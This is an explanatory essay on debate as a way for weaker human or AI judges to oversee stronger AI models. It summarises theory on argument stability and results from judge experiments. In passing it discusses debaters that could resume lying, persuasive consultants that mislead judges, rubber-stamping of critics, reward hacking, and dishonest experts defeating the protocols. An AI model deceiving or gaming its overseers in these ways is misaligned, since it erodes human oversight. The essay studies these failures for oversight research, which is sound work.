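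Suppose Alice makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his figure is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average she gains nothing, because she can't find the mistake in her own argument any better than Bob can. An honest Alice who knew that all ten claims were true would gain 0.1 every time. If Bob is reviewing Alice's code, he can likewise doubt it until she supplies enough convincing tests, so he doesn't have to find the bug himself.

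However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on each of their many parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small.

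Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are related, so *ρ* is 4. But if an argument needs all 40 of its steps to be right, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 40% chance that the argument fails.

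Brown-Cohen and colleagues give legal argument as an example of a field where stability should hold, because many pieces of uncertain evidence support one conclusion. That fits a trial with several witnesses to the same fact better than an appeal. An appellant normally has to show that the point was raised in time, that the judge made an error and that the error mattered. Failing on any one of these can lose the appeal, however strong the others are.

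An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and each round can contain only a few claims. The bound on Bob's computing needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims per round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so a judge could still be wrong about a particular question. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer that mistake to accepting a false argument.

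An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it by defining stability differently.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater because they doubt that developers can rely on having two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. In their main approach, a single system proves its answer to a weaker verifier, who spot-checks a few of the human judgements the answer depends on. This works only if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. One task they want to supervise is writing a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, and spot checks could easily miss a single bad clause.

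The approaches of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore both need arguments that can tolerate some error. Neither offers a general way to check a long argument that fails if any single step is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs, along with good human input and guarantees that the systems explore enough possible behaviours during training.

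### When most answers are right

Precision depends on how much of the work is faulty, so if a critic's skill stays the same, its flags will become less reliable as AI systems make fewer mistakes. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | 20% of answers are wrong | 2% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
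| Sound answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 67% | 14% |

The critic's likelihood ratio is 8 in both columns, so its precision falls only because there are fewer errors to find.

As with the critic of trial rulings, a judge who can't check the critic's flags may do better to ignore them. If 20% of 1,000 answers are wrong, following the critic every time produces 120 mistakes, compared with 200 from accepting every answer. If only 2% are wrong, following the critic produces 102 mistakes, compared with 20. The two policies do equally well when about 11% of answers are wrong. These totals count all mistakes equally, so the critic may still be worth following at lower error rates if accepting a faulty answer does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

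To get back to 67% precision when 2% of answers are wrong, the critic would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of sound answers to about 0.8%, while still catching 80% of the faulty ones. That may be difficult, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtler. Debate's reward doesn't necessarily help, since a critic still gains from a false objection to a sound answer if the judge believes it.

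Critics may also get worse if they rarely see an error. Irving and colleagues worry that two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, and that one of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by making systems debate older versions of their opponents. They could also plant errors in some of the answers so that the critic always has some to find.

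## Whether a weaker judge can tell sound objections from unsound ones

Researchers test whether weaker judges can tell sound objections from unsound ones by using questions with known answers. They count how often judges choose the right answer after hearing a debate. The results vary widely, partly because judges differ in ability and partly because researchers compare debate with different alternatives.

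### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a judge chooses between two answers, one right and one wrong. Two copies of a capable AI model debate for a few rounds, each defending a different answer. The debaters either can read a text that the judge can't see or are better at the task than the judge.

Researchers then compare debate with simpler setups, in which the judge either answers without help or hears from a consultant, a single model that argues unopposed for one answer. Researchers usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so it defends the wrong one about half the time.

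In the driveway case, a juror who lacks the text hears only the lines of the deed that the lawyers read aloud. A juror who lacks the skill has the whole deed but doesn't understand its legal terms.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a passage they couldn't read, while the debaters quoted from it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and stronger consultants made them less accurate because judges believed them more often. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

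When the judge can't see the text being debated, debate can help simply by showing her more of it. If one debater leaves out an inconvenient sentence, the other can quote it. When she can already see everything, the debaters have to help her understand it, which is closer to the problem of supervising a system that knows more than she does.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. Each person gave a first verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

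| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate was ten points ahead overall. The five-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). There were 448 sessions of each kind, but each person took part in several, so the sample is less informative than 896 independent judgements.

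Consultancy did badly mainly because the consultants were often wrong. When a wrong consultant opposed a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Across all sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues made the consultants wrong in about half the sessions so that the comparison with debate would be fair. But people would hardly use an adviser that was wrong half the time. The same results can be reweighted for a more reliable one. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, judges who hear only a consultant will be right in

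0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

of them. Debate stays at 70% in this calculation, because the judge hears a case for both answers however often the model is right.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Judge accepts every answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate's ten-point lead disappears once the model's answers are correct about 70% of the time. Above that accuracy, a judge would get more answers right by believing everything the model tells her than by judging a debate.

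Debate would still catch more errors. If the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, judges would reject about 70 of the wrong answers after debate and 37 after consultancy. But they would also reject about 125 more right answers after debate than after consultancy. Whether catching the extra errors is worth rejecting those right answers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

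The table assumes that judges respond to arguments the same way regardless of how often the model is right. In practice, a judge who knew the model was right 90% of the time would probably trust it more. Consultancy would then look even better overall, but judges would catch fewer errors.

### Judges who know that the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and had each person use it to answer four questions. Two were about law, and the other two were about medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

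People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the model was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments did better than those who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but they point to a similar pattern in Kenton and colleagues' work. There, when the model could choose which answer to defend, adding an opponent didn't consistently improve weak judges' overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate when the model had chosen the wrong answer and less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

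People overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its responses or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Those methods would probably fail against a model whose false claims were consistent with each other.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 answers online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the model whose answer they were checking. This group scored 73% and the others 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

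Earlier researchers had reported that people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that part of the gain probably came from people who already knew the answers to some questions the model got wrong. Such people can trust themselves on what they know and the model on the rest, without evaluating an argument. This will work less often as models answer more questions correctly.

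### When both debaters are wrong

The experiments described so far gave the judge one right answer to find. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research published experiments in which both debaters could be wrong. Each debater wrote its own solution to a problem, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In one set, GPT-5-mini wrote and defended computer programs before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano. Automated tests then showed which programs worked.

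| What the judge saw | Wrong programs that the judge accepted |
|---|---|
| The two programs only | 30% |
| The programs, with each author separately arguing for its own | 39% |
| The programs and a debate between the authors | 90% |

When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

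The same thing could happen in the driveway case if the strip of land belonged to the town. Each neighbour might prove that the other's deed didn't cover it. A careful judge would accept both objections as sound and conclude that neither neighbour owned the strip. But a judge who assumed that one of them did would count each objection as a point for the other side. In the standard experiment, one of the two sides is always right, so the experiment can't reveal this problem.

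Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with showing the judge only the programs, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. When the two authors argued separately, fewer than 5% of verdicts changed.

The 11% figure comes from one pair of small models on one coding test, and both programs were right in 82% of rounds, so cases with two wrong programs were fairly uncommon. But debate also did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons that varied the models, tasks and formats. It tied in four and did better in one, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, where the judge scored 80% after debate and 75% after consultancy. In that comparison, each debater drafted four versions of every speech and used the best.

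### When a critic helps

A few months later the same researchers got better results with a different format. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The judge then ruled the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

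They scored judges by macro-F1, which separately measures how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong answers, then averages the two scores. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 38 out of 100.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* covered five combinations of models and task in its first version, from May 2026. The June rewrite added three in maths and also reported how judges did when they saw the proposed answer without any further argument.

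| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 91 | 77 | 72 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 77 | 62 | 62 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 83 | 69 | 66 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69 | 54 | 64 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 58 | 54 | 63 |
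| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 74 | 74 | 73 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first five rows. In the fifth, however, the judge did just as well with the answer alone, so debate led only because the consultant's speeches had made the judge worse. In the fourth, debate's lead over the answer alone was a third of its lead over consultancy. Debate's lead also depended on the judge's instructions. On code, simpler instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's score under consultancy and cut debate's lead from 14 points to seven.

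Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three combinations that gained in the May paper, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after debate than after consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. A consultant makes any answer sound better, right or wrong, while a critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Rejecting wrong answers is particularly useful in training, because rewarding one teaches a model to produce more like it.

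Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's speech instead, while the judges that gained from debate kept checking.

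The May paper covers only five combinations, and both conditions held in three and failed in the other two, so its results can't show which condition mattered more. The judges that gained may also have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's. According to the June post, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably came on harder questions, which would explain part of that drop. Still, the post includes the caveat that judges may largely be rubber-stamping a critic that is better than they are. In that case, the critic's opinion would be useful, but we would have little evidence that the judge could tell the critic's sound objections from its unsound ones.

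A reader of the post objected that this wasn't adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree, so it had less incentive to invent a flaw than a debater assigned to oppose. The results therefore support getting a second opinion from a strong model more than relying on a motivated critic.

After the critic's first statement, further argument made almost no difference to the verdicts, though this may depend on the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debates held during a model's training. The researchers weakened one judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. That judge stayed more accurate when the first debater could answer the critic, but preliminary tests showed no such benefit for a normal judge.

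### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same set of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Each person judged only one debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

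| Judge | Right before | Right after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.30% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
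| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The experiments included 507 people, but the percentages in the first row correspond to only 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. About half should have been right at the start by chance, so some of this large gain may have come from people who guessed wrong the first time and then guessed again. The 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

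The evidence that debate beats consultancy for people is weaker than the two *p*-values suggest. After consultancy, 39 of 80 people were right. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25). The debate group improved more, but it also started ten points lower.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, about 48% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 59% afterwards. The pooled result is better evidence that debate helps people, though the gain is about ten points rather than 16.

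GPT-5.2's improvement was 11 more correct verdicts out of 198. The 198 verdicts came from about 100 pairs of statements, because the model judged each debate twice with the arguments in a different order. If it usually gave the same verdict both times, the effective sample size is closer to 99 and the improvement may no longer be significant. GPT-5.2 was also the only one of the five commercial models with a significant gain in this setting.

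Claude Sonnet 4's decline is even weaker evidence, since its *p*-value of 0.068 is above the usual threshold. Better evidence that debate can make a judge worse comes from Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, whose accuracy fell by 25 points.

The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. GPT-5.2's wrong verdicts fell from 30 to 19, or by 37%, while those of the 92 people fell from 54 to 39, or by 28%. The commercial models also remained far more accurate than people, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. A model that has already learned most of the answers has less to gain from a debate. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so a few of the supposedly right answers could be wrong.

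Carro and colleagues tested models for confirmation bias by instructing some judges to begin with a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief rose from 91% to 93% after debate, while those with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever belief the judge started with, but the model may just have been following its instructions to argue from a given perspective, though also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

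Letting judges discuss their verdicts didn't reliably help. People's accuracy stayed at about 62–63% after a group discussion. In panels of three Claude judges, one judge sometimes disagreed with the other two after the debate. In the discussion that followed, lone judges who were right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern, although with three judges this could be chance.

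### Experts who try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two expert models that disagree look for the specific point that divides them, and either may change its position. They continue until they agree or have completed five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives an answer.

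The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right at the start.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Experts try to agree | 62.1% |
| Always trust the stronger expert | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 30 points over judging alone, but nearly all of that gain came from narrowing the choice to the experts' two answers. The judge could have scored 50% by tossing a coin between them, and the arguments added nothing on average.

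The collaborative method beat debate by 13 points, but most of this lead came from one pair of experts, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the lead was four points, and judges did better than with either method when the two experts argued separately. GPT-4, a stronger judge, did slightly better with debate than with the collaborative method.

The weak judge also contributed little to the collaborative method's success. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the results reported for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The method works if the expert who is right usually persuades the one who is wrong. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest, and say that dishonest experts would leave both methods vulnerable.

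Jiang and colleagues chose questions that one expert had answered correctly, so they also left out cases in which both experts began with a wrong answer. If both had made the same mistake, they would not have disagreed, and the judge would have had no warning of the error.
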